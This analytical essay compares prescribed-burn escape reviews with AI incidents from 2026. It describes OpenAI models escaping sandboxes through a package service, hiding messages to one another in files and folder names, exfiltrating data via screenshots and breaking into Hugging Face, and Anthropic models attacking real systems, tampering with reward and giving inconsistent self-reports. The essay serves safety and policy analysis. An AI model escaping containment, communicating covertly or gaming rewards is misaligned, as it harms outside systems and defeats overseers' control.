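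The patrol was probably right that there was no smoke, but it checked the burn before the strongest wind arrived. The reviewers recommended basing mop-up standards on the forecast and on how completely the fuel had burned, neither of which a fixed distance takes into account.

Much the same happened to another Colorado crew ten years later. The U.S. Forest Service's *Simms FLA, Fire Environment Analysis, and Declared Wildfire Review* (2023) describes a 188-acre burn near Montrose that went well on 16 May 2022. Crews mopped up and patrolled for three days as the smoke declined. Then a cold front arrived, as forecast, and the burn became a wildfire.

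### Calf Canyon, January to April 2022

The Calf Canyon fire began as a pile burn in the same ranger district as the Las Dispensas burn. The Santa Fe National Forest's *District Wide Pile Burn Plan* (2021) rated the work as low in complexity. It allowed burning only when snow covered the whole unit and required a crew of at least three. The planners relied on the snow to hold the fire and wrote that "holding will not be an issue".

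The burn boss was supposed to watch the weather after ignition and make sure the snow remained until someone declared the burn out. Qualified staff had to patrol until then, but the burn boss decided how often. The plan called for monitoring the piles by eye, and its instructions for patrol and monitoring gave no test for deciding that a pile was out. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) records that an earlier pile burn in the district had escaped after its snow melted.

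By 26 January, crews had burned piles on 266 acres and reported that the fire had consumed them fully, according to the Santa Fe National Forest's *SFNF Continues Gallinas WUI Prescribed Pile Burn* (2022). That met the plan's objective of burning at least 80 percent of the material. But a pile can burn down almost completely and still leave hot charcoal under the ash. The plan also required continuous snow cover. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* mentions "varying amounts of snow cover" during ignition, which raises some doubt about whether that requirement was met, though the cover may still have been continuous each day.

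The pile burn ended on 29 January, but heat survived underground through three snowfalls. On the night of 8 April, an aircraft mapping the Hermits Peak fire detected heat at the pile site, about four miles west of the fire. The next day crews dug a line around 1.5 acres. They then watched for a couple of days to make sure there was no heat or flame near the edge, according to the Santa Fe National Forest's *Fire Investigators Determine Cause of Calf Canyon Fire* (2022).

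Aircraft detected heat again on 10 and 11 April. The next five mapping flights, between 13 and 18 April, recorded none. On 19 April the fire crossed its line, and by the early hours of 21 April it covered about 220 acres. On 22 April, winds of 40 to 50 miles an hour drove both fires 11 miles northwest, and they merged.

The five flights that detected no heat may be little better evidence than one, because all five could have missed it for the same reason. Wildfire Today could not establish that the flights covered the pile site or that the analyst had examined it closely, and the heat may also have been too deep for the camera. If each flight had instead had an independent, even chance of finding the heat, all five would have missed it only 3 percent of the time.

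The Santa Fe National Forest's statement said the fire had "reignited" on 19 April. Wildfire Today called this misleading, because nobody had ever completely put out the piles. The distinction matters because a crew that suspects the old fire is still burning will dig into the piles rather than just watch for new flames.

### How managers check for heat now

Firefighters in the Forest Service's Southwestern Region now check piles with handheld thermal devices and drones, according to the Rio Rancho Observer's *Forest Service to blame for Cerro Pelado Fire near Jemez Springs*. Staff on the Carson National Forest in northern New Mexico have watched burned areas longer and more thoroughly since 2022, an official said in the U.S. Forest Service's *Fire managers call all prescribed fires out*.

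In 2026, managers of the Santa Fe National Forest ordered a flight over every unit they had burned that autumn and winter, using a camera that could detect a heat source as small as a dinner plate. They declared the burns out only after the camera found no heat, and patrols still continued (*All Prescribed Fire Projects Declared Out; No Heat Detected*, Los Alamos Daily Post, 2026). Continuing the patrols is wise, since the Cerro Pelado investigator found heat by digging beneath the surface of a pile.

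Managers were also much more patient with the Calf Canyon fire once it had become a disaster. In August 2022, after heavy monsoon rain and a month of monitoring, they had "high confidence" that no heat remained, according to InciWeb's *Calf Canyon Fire Update August 21, 2022* (2022), but they still did not declare the fire out.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

OpenAI also treated a problem as solved too early. Its sandboxes obtained approved software through an internal package service, so that models could install tools without internet access. Models found ways to get out through that service, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates.

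| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service and left messages there for one another | An internal team saw both at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during a hacking evaluation | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required |
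| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service | Found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the models' credentials |
| 5–7 July | No activity reported | Blocked the known routes, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed hacking evaluations |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet by another route and found a new way to leave messages | Did not detect the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Did not detect the break-in |
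| 16–17 July | No activity reported | Contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a breach, to ask whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Regained administrator control of the package service | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face, informed the company and stopped the evaluation |

The alert that led to the discovery came eleven days after the first internet access following the restart. Rep. Ted Lieu's office put the gap at four days, but it may have counted from a later event.

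The advice on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is the easiest decision to criticise. Responders had found the source of the alert, and they knew that models in the evaluation were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Tracing the activity to a test did not show that it had stayed inside the test. Continuing may have seemed safe because a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The models kept control of the service for another eight days.

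The response on 5 July was better. Responders found the damage, shut down the service and fixed the flaw they knew about. After an ordinary break-in, that might have been enough to keep the attacker out for a while. But OpenAI was running the attacker, and it restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between models were, although an internal team had seen some in May.

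### What OpenAI had not put out

OpenAI had closed the known routes, but this didn't change what the models had learned, and they still tended to look for new ones. An internal research model that was never meant for release did most of the damage. It had trained while the unintended messages and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that models in this training had sometimes been rewarded for cheating, and that probing beyond the permitted limits had become more common as one training run went on.

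The evaluation also gave the models a reason to look. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. They made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing the unsolved tasks before 7 July would have taken away much of the model's reason to look, though it would not have fixed the model itself.

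On 19 July, an internal model that had taken no part in the earlier break-in found keys and code that earlier runs had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. Much of this material probably dated from after the restart, so clearing the storage on 5 July might not have helped.

OpenAI notes that all this is easier to see in hindsight, but concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. It was much more thorough the second time. It rebuilt the affected computer cluster, removed the package service from the research sandboxes, and blocked the evaluation from running. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July, they found one more version still running, with little traffic. A burn crew can similarly miss a pile when it thinks it has checked them all.

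### How Anthropic stopped and restarted

Anthropic attached more conditions to its restarts. After the break-ins it disclosed in July, it paused hacking evaluations of unreleased models by outside groups, and briefly paused its own. Before resuming its own evaluations, it added the monitor that blocks escape attempts, moved the riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation, and searched the records of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system.

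The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and reopened them in groups. Most were running again by the end of August, while the others still needed human review or an improved monitor. Restarting in groups is sensible because the company can reopen each environment when it is ready, without holding all of them to the standard that the hardest cases require.

But Anthropic resumed its evaluations before it had finished fixing the misconfigurations or knew why the models had behaved as they did. It relied mainly on better containment, much as OpenAI did when it restarted on 7 July, though Anthropic used several layers and OpenAI blocked a few routes. The later simulations suggest that some of the behaviour remained even in newer models.

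The month-long freeze of training environments in April dealt more directly with behaviour, because no repaired environment could return without passing a new review. Anthropic had a backlog of unchecked environments and had also found that it was accidentally training some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the system, and those responsible for the environments tested and repaired them.

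An experiment supports the idea that flawed training environments have lasting effects on a model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the flawed environments were so concentrated, the experiment does not show how much harm a few of them would do in an ordinary training run.

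Anthropic's security effort that spring also closed the kind of route that OpenAI's models used. The company retired some shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Its exit criteria had a gap, but they made the return to normal work depend on a result. OpenAI ended its first pause after two days, once staff had dealt with the known flaw.

### "Cold to the touch" for a model

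Waiting helps to put out a fire because smouldering wood eventually burns up or gets wet. A stored model, however, would have the same weights after a six-month pause, and the same tendency to look for ways to escape. A pause makes the model safer only if people use the time to change the model or its surroundings.

The closest equivalent to putting the fire out is to go back to a version of the model from before it learned the behaviour, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training in February. This works best when the behaviour appears suddenly and someone notices it early. In the run that OpenAI examined, the probing grew gradually, so there may be no obvious version to return to.

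If the developer keeps the model, the developer could rerun the original tasks, including the ones nobody can solve, in a sealed copy of the environment and see whether the model still tries to leave. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60 independent runs with no attempt just to rule out an attempt rate above 5 percent.

They also need to test in the equivalent of a strong wind, because short runs could be as misleading as a patrol on a calm morning. OpenAI found that the longer its models could work on a task, the more likely they were to join in the unauthorised messages. The surrounding software also affects the result. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation fell by a factor of more than 100 in early experiments when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers. A clean result in that setting would be good news for customers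 but would not justify restarting an evaluation that runs without those protections.

Even a thorough test can't confirm that a model is safe as conclusively as touching ash can confirm that it is cold. The model may recognise the test, or find a route that the testers didn't think to include. So the developer should keep monitoring after the restart, as the Santa Fe managers kept patrolling after a flight found no heat. The developer should also search for leftover accounts, keys and messages, and for other copies of the model.

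Somebody then has to decide that the work can resume. The Colorado State Forest Service's *Pingree Park Piles Plan* includes a "fire out certification", a form on which a named person confirms that all the fire is out and the site needs no further patrol. OpenAI now restores models one use at a time, with limits on their environment and network access, and a similar signature would fit that process well. The signer should not be the person whose evaluation is waiting to restart. Before signing, they should hear from the security staff, the people running the evaluation and the people who trained the model, because in early July no single group at OpenAI seems to have had all the relevant information.

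The certificate should cover one model in one setting, and lapse if the developer gives the model more time, new tools or a different network. It should also lapse if anyone sees the old behaviour again, even if it stays within the boundary.

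## What reviews after an escape find, and whether anything changes

Every time a prescribed burn escapes, the federal agencies must produce a declared wildfire review, which checks whether the burn followed its plan and policy. They can also choose to do a facilitated learning analysis, which focuses on what the people involved saw and thought at the time.

### Two kinds of review

A forest manager starts the required review. NWCG recommends an independent team of peers, ideally from more than one agency, but does not insist on it. The team describes the burn's setting and objectives, sets out a chronology and records the lessons that participants drew. It must also analyse five things:

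- the season, the weather and the conditions on site before the escape
- whether the plan followed policy
- whether the crew followed the plan
- the qualifications, experience and involvement of the manager who approved the burn
- the qualifications and experience of key staff

The report must include recommendations with deadlines only if the agency's policy requires them. The report goes to the agency's national head of fuels work, who should pass a copy to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center, a public online archive.

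A learning analysis doesn't have to cover those five topics. NWCG's *What Is the FLA?* describes it as a way to promote learning instead of blame when investigating accidents. The chief of the Forest Service has supported the method since 2014.

The two formats can give very different accounts of the same fire. In April 2018, the Redondo burn in New Mexico escaped during an 11-hour wind event. The U.S. Forest Service's *Redondo Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) opens with the dates, the wind and the spot fires that crews couldn't secure. The agency's *Redondo Escaped Prescribed Fire Facilitated Learning Analysis* (2018) opens with "This is not a simple story" and treats the escape as a set of overlapping personal stories, each shaped partly by the pressures that person was under.

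More senior officials call for reviews of more damaging fires. A forest supervisor asked for the learning analysis of a small escape in the Gallinas watershed in 2018, and a regional forester asked for the one on Redondo. The chief launched the Las Dispensas review on 10 May 2022, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022).

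### Five groups of causes

GAO sorted the causes in the Forest Service's reviews of 43 escapes into five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Plan | Wrong vegetation, nothing about neighbouring land, no instructions for responding to an escape |
| Weather forecast | Readings from somewhere other than the site, or readings that staff misinterpreted |
| Implementation | Lighting more often than the plan specified, not measuring fuel moisture, not monitoring the site afterwards |
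| Staff and equipment | Too few trained people, crews leaving for other work, no agreement that would let partners help |
| Pressure | Burning despite doubts because the season or the funding was about to end |

The list has no totals, so it doesn't show which group matters most. It also depends on what the original reviewers chose to write down. GAO's analysts found that the reviews varied in format and content. If a reviewer never asked about pressure, the analysts would have found no mention of it in that review.

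Escapes rarely have a single cause. In one pile burn that GAO examined, the moisture readings overstated how wet the fuel was. High winds then spread the fire beyond the piles, and two crews left for other projects while it was still burning.

Suppose that a bad moisture reading, an unexpected wind and a missing crew each affect one burn in ten, independently of the others, and that a fire escapes only when all three happen together. One burn in a thousand would then escape, which is close to the real rate. In those thousand burns, 271 would have at least one of the three faults, and 270 of those would look like successes, so an agency that reviewed only its escapes would never study them.

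Reviewing only escapes would also make it hard to tell causes from ordinary imperfections. A reviewer who looks hard enough at any escape will find a fire engine that arrived late or a vague instruction, but many burns that went well probably had those too. NWCG therefore encourages managers to review successful burns as well, but does not require it.

### The 2018 escape in the same district

The ranger district that lit both burns behind the 2022 New Mexico fire had been through a review four years earlier. In October 2017 it began burning piles in the Gallinas watershed, above the city of Las Vegas. The little snow that fell melted quickly, and fire crept away from the piles. The fire stayed within the project area, but managers declared it a wildfire on 18 January 2018 because they feared that ash would get into the city's water.

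In the required review, the U.S. Forest Service found that the plan followed policy, the crew followed the plan, and everyone was qualified. The reviewers also found that crews had relied on winter snow to stop the fire from creeping and saw no need for control lines while snow was on the ground. That had worked in normal winters, but a dry La Niña winter was setting in. There had been a warning when an earlier pile burn in the same watershed became hard to control after its snow melted and started small fires on private land.

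The review made no recommendations. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire FLA* (2018), the learning analysis of the same fire, focused on communication and on preparation and risk. Several burn bosses had taken turns, and handovers between them were not always clear. Crews asked to help thought they could refuse. Staff disagreed about whether individual units needed control lines and how to deal with branches left over from thinning. The analysis recommended clearer instructions, a review of the planning cycle, and face-to-face conversations between burn bosses and managers, but made no recommendation about what to do when the snow melts.

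In January 2022, the district again lit piles in snow, and one became the Calf Canyon fire. The plan's rules on snow cover may have been a response to 2018, but the plan still relied on snow to contain the fire. The link with Las Dispensas is weaker because it was a broadcast burn that escaped for other reasons, although debris from thinning fed that fire too.

Similarly, in Victoria, Australia, a prescribed burn escaped from the Cobaw State Forest in 2003. In 2012 the escape became the basis of a staff ride, in which firefighters visit the scene of an old fire and work through the decisions made there. In 2015 another burn escaped in the same area and destroyed homes.

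The two districts show that an agency can understand a failure, write it down and still repeat much of it. They can't show that reviews usually fail, because an escape that a review prevented would not appear in the record.

### National reviews and unfinished reforms

The Forest Service reviewed its whole burning program in 2003, 2007 and 2022, and according to GAO it found similar staffing and training problems each time.

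The 2022 review accompanied a pause in burning of about 90 days and made seven recommendations that the agency had to carry out before burning again. The agency had carried them out by January 2023. Most called for changes to forms, briefings and approvals, which headquarters could make by issuing instructions. Training enough burn bosses takes far longer. Officials told GAO that mastering large burns can take ten years or more.

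GAO then compared the reforms with five practices that help agencies change. It found that the Forest Service had generally followed one, involving staff and outside groups. It had only partly followed the other four: setting goals, planning its workforce, tracking the work, and keeping leaders' attention on it. The review had listed more than 40 further actions for the agency to consider, but the agency had not decided which to take or when. An advisory team met regularly until December 2023 and did not meet again. The coordinator's job passed to a manager who had other duties.

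The agency also still measured its success mainly in acres treated, although it acknowledged in its own documents that this can push staff to burn in worse conditions. Officials on one national forest told GAO that they had replaced acreage targets with a goal of never missing a burn window, and that they now burned more efficiently than their neighbours. The new goal probably removes some year-end pressure, but it could make it harder to cancel a burn when conditions are doubtful.

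GAO made four recommendations in June 2024, one for each practice that the agency had only partly followed. GAO's website lists all four as open, which means GAO has not received evidence that the work is complete. The agency may have done more than the list shows.

It is too early to tell from the number of escapes whether the reforms worked. If the reforms halved a rate that would otherwise have stayed at 4.3 escapes a year, three years of data would have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant fall. The agency also burned far fewer acres in 2025, which would reduce escapes even if each burn were as risky as before.

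### Who learns from a review

For *Using Escaped Prescribed Fire Reviews to Improve Organizational Learning* (2012), Black, Saveland and colleagues held five two-day workshops in 2011 to ask 67 people, from seasonal firefighters to national officials, about these reviews. Four in five had taken part in one, either as a reviewer or as someone under review.

Participants reported learning a lot from escapes, but mostly during the fire or immediately afterwards, before the formal review began. Review team members also learned a lot, and some started writing burn plans differently. Hardly anyone described lessons spreading through the whole organisation, except when a very large fire led to new national policy. Many did not know particular reports existed, sometimes including reports on their own fires, and most had no time to read long ones. They saw little sign that anyone tracked whether units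 had carried out the recommendations.

Most people who had been through a learning analysis thought it taught the local crew more than other reviews did. Regional and national staff found its reports less useful, partly because some lacked the detail another unit would need. Black and colleagues concluded that agencies needed both kinds of learning. They saw the suggestion of separate reviews for crews and managers as a symptom of the divide between the two groups, but thought separate reviews might bring some improvement if the groups could not agree on a shared purpose.

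These are volunteers' impressions from 15 years ago. Nobody compared later burns by units that had a good review with later burns by units that did not. Still, the 2018 Gallinas reviews fit the pattern well.

The 2008 rules required every review to include a summary of causes, but the current standard does not, which may have made it harder to compare escapes. By March 2024, the Forest Service was piloting a template with a section for contributing factors, and it planned to add those factors to its database of escapes.

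### Blame and accountability

People who lose their homes to a fire the government started want someone held responsible. In July 2023, after investigators traced the Cerro Pelado fire to a Forest Service pile burn, New Mexico Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham said she was outraged by the agency's negligence and promised to keep holding the federal government accountable.

Supporters of blame-free reviews reply that witnesses who fear punishment keep quiet, and the workshops support this claim. Black and colleagues found widespread mistrust of managers' motives for holding reviews, especially among younger firefighters, and participants said that crews "shut down" when a review felt like a witch-hunt. When witnesses keep quiet, reviewers have only partial evidence and may misunderstand the escape.

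The two sides are often talking about different things. Black and colleagues distinguish culpability (being guilty) from accountability (having to explain). The governor was criticising an agency, and an agency can publish a full account, compensate the victims and meet deadlines for reform without punishing a burn boss who describes an honest mistake. Congress has set up a compensation fund for the 2022 fire. Witness protections should not cover anyone who lies to the reviewers or knowingly breaks the plan.

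The required review makes this harder than necessary because two of its five topics concern individuals' qualifications, which a burn boss could easily take as a personal judgement. NWCG recommends analysing these topics separately from the lessons, and reviewers can usually do that analysis from documents.

A review can also be so careful to avoid blame that nobody has to act on it. The 2018 learning analysis addressed most of its recommendations to groups such as "forest fire staff" and gave no deadlines. Naming a person and a date for each recommendation would have made someone responsible for carrying it out, without punishing anyone for the escape.

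The review is also for the families who lost homes, although the standard says little about them. After a 2024 workshop in Santa Fe on learning from the Hermits Peak fire, the Southwest Fire Science Consortium (2025) recommended communication that takes people's trauma into account.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July 2026, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures. It said a faulty setup had given the models internet access, and they attacked real computers because they thought the computers were part of the exercise. In September, the company also blamed the models themselves, citing biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish a task).

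The July explanation relied mostly on what the models had written as they worked. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from that writing alone.

The most persuasive new evidence came from replaying the Mythos 5 incident with different clues about whether the situation was simulated. If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. But it acted about as often as before until the clues showed unambiguously that the situation was real. The belief therefore mattered somewhat, but the model needed far less evidence to keep it than to give it up.

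The original record supports the same conclusion. Several times, when Mythos 5 found a sign that it was on the real internet, it noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. If its decision to proceed had depended on the difference, it would have had a reason to stop and check.

Anthropic also questioned the model afterwards. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them. This resembles the firefighters who stopped talking openly in front of reviewers, although the model's reasons may be nothing like theirs. An investigator can't rely on the model's own account, whether it admits harm or denies it. Studies of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

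The July diagnosis was more incomplete than wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, and escapes rarely have a single cause. However, the diagnosis affects which repairs are needed. An operational failure requires a better sandbox, but biased reasoning also requires changes in training and monitors that don't rely on a model's own account of where it is.

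Anthropic could not find a single origin for the problem in its training. The training records contained examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks did not seem to reward it directly. More alignment training reduced it. The company has studied only the first three incidents in depth. It now plans to publish findings about model behaviour regularly, with criteria for what it will report.

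### OpenAI's report and the outside investigators

How far back reviewers look affects which causes they find. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach goes back to 8 May, two months before its models escaped through a flaw in the package service on 8 July. On 8 May, a model in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the model could not reach. The model spent a long time looking for a workaround, tried to break into the package service, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another model used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other models found such notes and began to reply.

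A report that covered events only from July onward would have blamed a software flaw. The longer chronology also identifies impossible tasks, a password that many models shared, and an internal team's sighting of the problem in May that did not lead to a wider response. The Las Dispensas reviewers similarly attributed the escape partly to thinning work from 2008.

OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. The report therefore omits much of what GAO would classify under staff and pressure, such as who was on call on 27 June and what they stood to lose by stopping the evaluation. Those questions may be more embarrassing, but a fire review would normally cover them in the same document as physical conditions such as the weather.

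Both companies brought in outsiders. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI drew on their assessment in its own analysis and said the two organisations would publish an independent report. The independent report matters because readers can't tell from a company's summary where the outsiders disagreed with it.

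Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four of its incidents. METR gets records from outside the period of the break-ins and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but a stronger agreement would have let METR decide whether to extend it.

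These arrangements are in some ways better than the fire service's, whose review teams usually come from the same agency or a neighbouring one. But the companies chose to invite the investigators, whereas a federal forest manager cannot waive the review of an escape.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

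Anthropic's four incidents probably would not have qualified, because no injuries were reported and the company found no attempt at concealment. The Hugging Face breach is more debatable, because OpenAI's models got around its network controls.

New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face seems to count as a serious cybersecurity breach, though it is less clear how the rules apply to a model that nobody outside the company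 can use.

A short reporting deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026 and Anthropic found it in August, so a 72-hour rule would have produced a report seven months after the break-in.

These reports also go to officials, who may learn from them, but not to other developers. California exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so an engineer setting up a similar sandbox at another company will not learn from them.

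### What a public archive of AI incidents would need

Anyone can look up an escaped burn. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas RX Review 2018* (2018) is a typical entry, with the place, date and type of incident, a short account and keywords. One keyword is "Transition", so a burn boss about to hand over a fire can search for other fires in which a handover caused trouble.

Volunteers already collect AI failures in public databases, but they work largely from news reports. An archive more like the one for fires would need developers' own reviews and a rule about when to file them. The rule should cover any test or release in which a model gets outside its permitted boundary, whether or not it does harm. A rule that required harm would have excluded the messages that OpenAI's models left for one another in May. Each developer should also name the person who files the report,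 because participants in the 2011 workshops often could not say who was responsible for sending a review to the fire archive.

The reviews should follow a common outline. The five topics of a wildfire review apply fairly well to AI: the conditions before the incident, whether the test plan followed the company's policy, whether staff followed the plan, who approved it, and what experience they had. An AI review would also need to cover the model's own behaviour, with enough of the record for outsiders to check the diagnosis. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript for that purpose. Including the number of similar tests that ran without trouble would help readers calculate an incident rate.

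The archive could publish the outline at once and the technical details after a set period, as security researchers already do. The details would have to wait because an account of a software flaw, unlike a fire review, can help someone cause harm until the maker has fixed the flaw. The archive should also ask developers to keep the transcripts out of training data, because models learn from public text and could pick up the methods.

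Few firefighters read long incident reports, and the same would probably be true of long reports on AI incidents. Workshop participants said they learned most from exercises that put them in the crew's position. The AI equivalent is a simulation that other developers can run on their own models, and Anthropic has already built one based partly on OpenAI's breach. Sharing such simulations through the archive would let a small developer test for a failure it has never experienced. Developers could keep some versions private so that a model could not pass just by learning the published one.

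Staff would need protection when they contribute to a review. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule could protect engineers who report honest mistakes, while leaving the company liable for the damage. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's guide to learning analyses, *Learning from Unintended Outcomes (LfUO) Implementation Guide 2024*, is meant for any organisation, so an AI company could start using it without waiting for a law.

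Finally, someone has to compare the reports. The *2012 Escaped Prescribed Fire Review Summary* did this for one year of escapes and drew lessons such as "Plan for potential, not for current conditions." In Victoria, an inspector-general outside the fire agency has published summaries of investigations into burns that crossed their control lines. In the United States, GAO has followed up on the Forest Service's reforms, but only because a member of Congress asked it to after the largest fire in New Mexico's history. An AI archive would need permanent staff to compare reports, and the authority to ask each developer, a year later, which recommendations it had carried out.

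## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks, tested on a sample release plan

Any lesson that AI developers take from burn crews rests on an argument by analogy, which infers from known similarities between two things that they share a further feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for separating good analogical arguments from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" and "is the same length as" follow the same logical rules, but the fact that swans of one colour tend to gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

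The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test, in which the known similarities should have a causal link to the conclusion and no known difference should affect the essential causes. The encyclopedia describes the causal requirement as too strict for mathematics and for some statistical arguments. But the requirement suits safety work, because a precaution is useful only if it interferes with a cause.

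Fires spread when wind carries embers, whereas jailbreaks spread when people copy them, so the rules for how wide to make a fireline don't apply to AI. The lesson about test fires does carry over. A test fire in light fuel misleads the crew because that fuel isn't representative of the rest of the burn unit, and a developer who tests a model only on tasks it can finish makes the same sampling mistake.

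Even a good analogy often shows only that an idea is worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory. Metal points attracted the electricity, so he suggested they might attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made." AI developers can often test the ideas an analogy suggests themselves.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

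The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies that people have used for AI. It includes fire as a useful invention like electricity, a comparison that draws attention to economic growth and inequality rather than escapes. It also describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

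The comparison with prescribed burns is also biased toward release. Managers burn because the forest will probably burn anyway, so the comparison suggests that AI releases are necessary and that a few escapes must be accepted. That suggestion suits developers, but it is one of the weakest parts of the analogy, because a model doesn't become more capable unless somebody trains it.

Nuclear technology is the comparison that AI developers and governments hear most. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Some recommend "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show beforehand that certain risks are below a set threshold. Others propose an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Critics reply that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and that countries don't agree about the risks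 of AI. Hatz argues that such mismatches are useful because they can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

Nuclear regulation is probably the better guide to accidents that nobody could tolerate, and fire management is probably the better guide to frequent work by small crews under time pressure. Experience in both fields supports incident reports and limits set in advance, which makes a stronger case for them than either field could alone. Neither field helps much with publishing model weights. Hatz reports that this has no direct nuclear parallel, and it has none in fire management either.

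### Where the hazards differ

Unlike an ember, a model can try another way past a barrier that stops it. An ember that lands on bare soil goes out, and the next one is no more likely to find a gap. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's models tried to reach the internet and the network controls blocked it. According to OpenAI, the model then got past those controls by exploiting the internal package service. Earlier models had left messages for one another in files on that service. After OpenAI restricted it, models wrote their messages in folder names instead.

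This makes a hacking test more dangerous than a burn with an equally good boundary. A second barrier lowers the chance that wind will carry fire across, but it may only delay a model that keeps trying, and the delay helps little unless somebody is watching. The developer should therefore treat a blocked attempt as a warning. Unlike fire, however, models respond to instructions. In Anthropic's replays, a direct note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 from acting against the real company.

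Fire follows the same physics on every burn, and the Forest Service lights thousands of burns a year. Each new AI model differs from the last in ways that nobody can calculate beforehand, so neither the escape rate nor any numerical limit from prescribed burning applies to AI. Developers have fewer past cases to study than burn crews do, but they can learn much more from each. A crew can never relight the same hillside on the same afternoon, while developers can copy a model and rerun the same dangerous moment hundreds of times, changing one detail each time.

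Burned ground resists fire until the vegetation grows back. Patched software is the closest equivalent, since attackers can no longer use a flaw once people have installed the fix. That protection can run out even if nobody changes the software, because a stronger model may find flaws that an earlier one missed.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that publishing software flaws has traditionally helped defenders, but that the social weaknesses AI can exploit may be much harder to fix, or impossible. A company can update its browsers in a day, but it has no similar fix for employees who trust a voice that sounds familiar. Early release to defenders therefore makes more sense for a model that is good at hacking than for one that is good at fraud.

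Rain or snow eventually helps end a wildfire that crews can't control. Nothing similar ends the use of copied weights, so developers should be much more reluctant to publish weights than managers are to light a burn. A model that stays on the developer's computers is easier to stop than a large fire, because the developer can switch it off in minutes.

A fire also has an edge, so crews know where to work and officials know whom to evacuate. A model with an internet connection can reach systems in any country, and the developer may not know whom to warn. During the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's models sent data through a public web-testing service and a screenshot service, then read the result from the screenshot. Distance slows a fire, which has to burn the land between two towns, but an attack on a widely used program can hit computers in both at once. A software update can reach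 those computers just as quickly, but only if their owners install it.

### Who pays when something escapes

People who live near a burn carry much of the risk, but they also stand to benefit. The Las Dispensas burn was meant to protect the water supply of the city below it. Hugging Face had no comparable stake in OpenAI's evaluation. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to protection from an AI test than from a burn.

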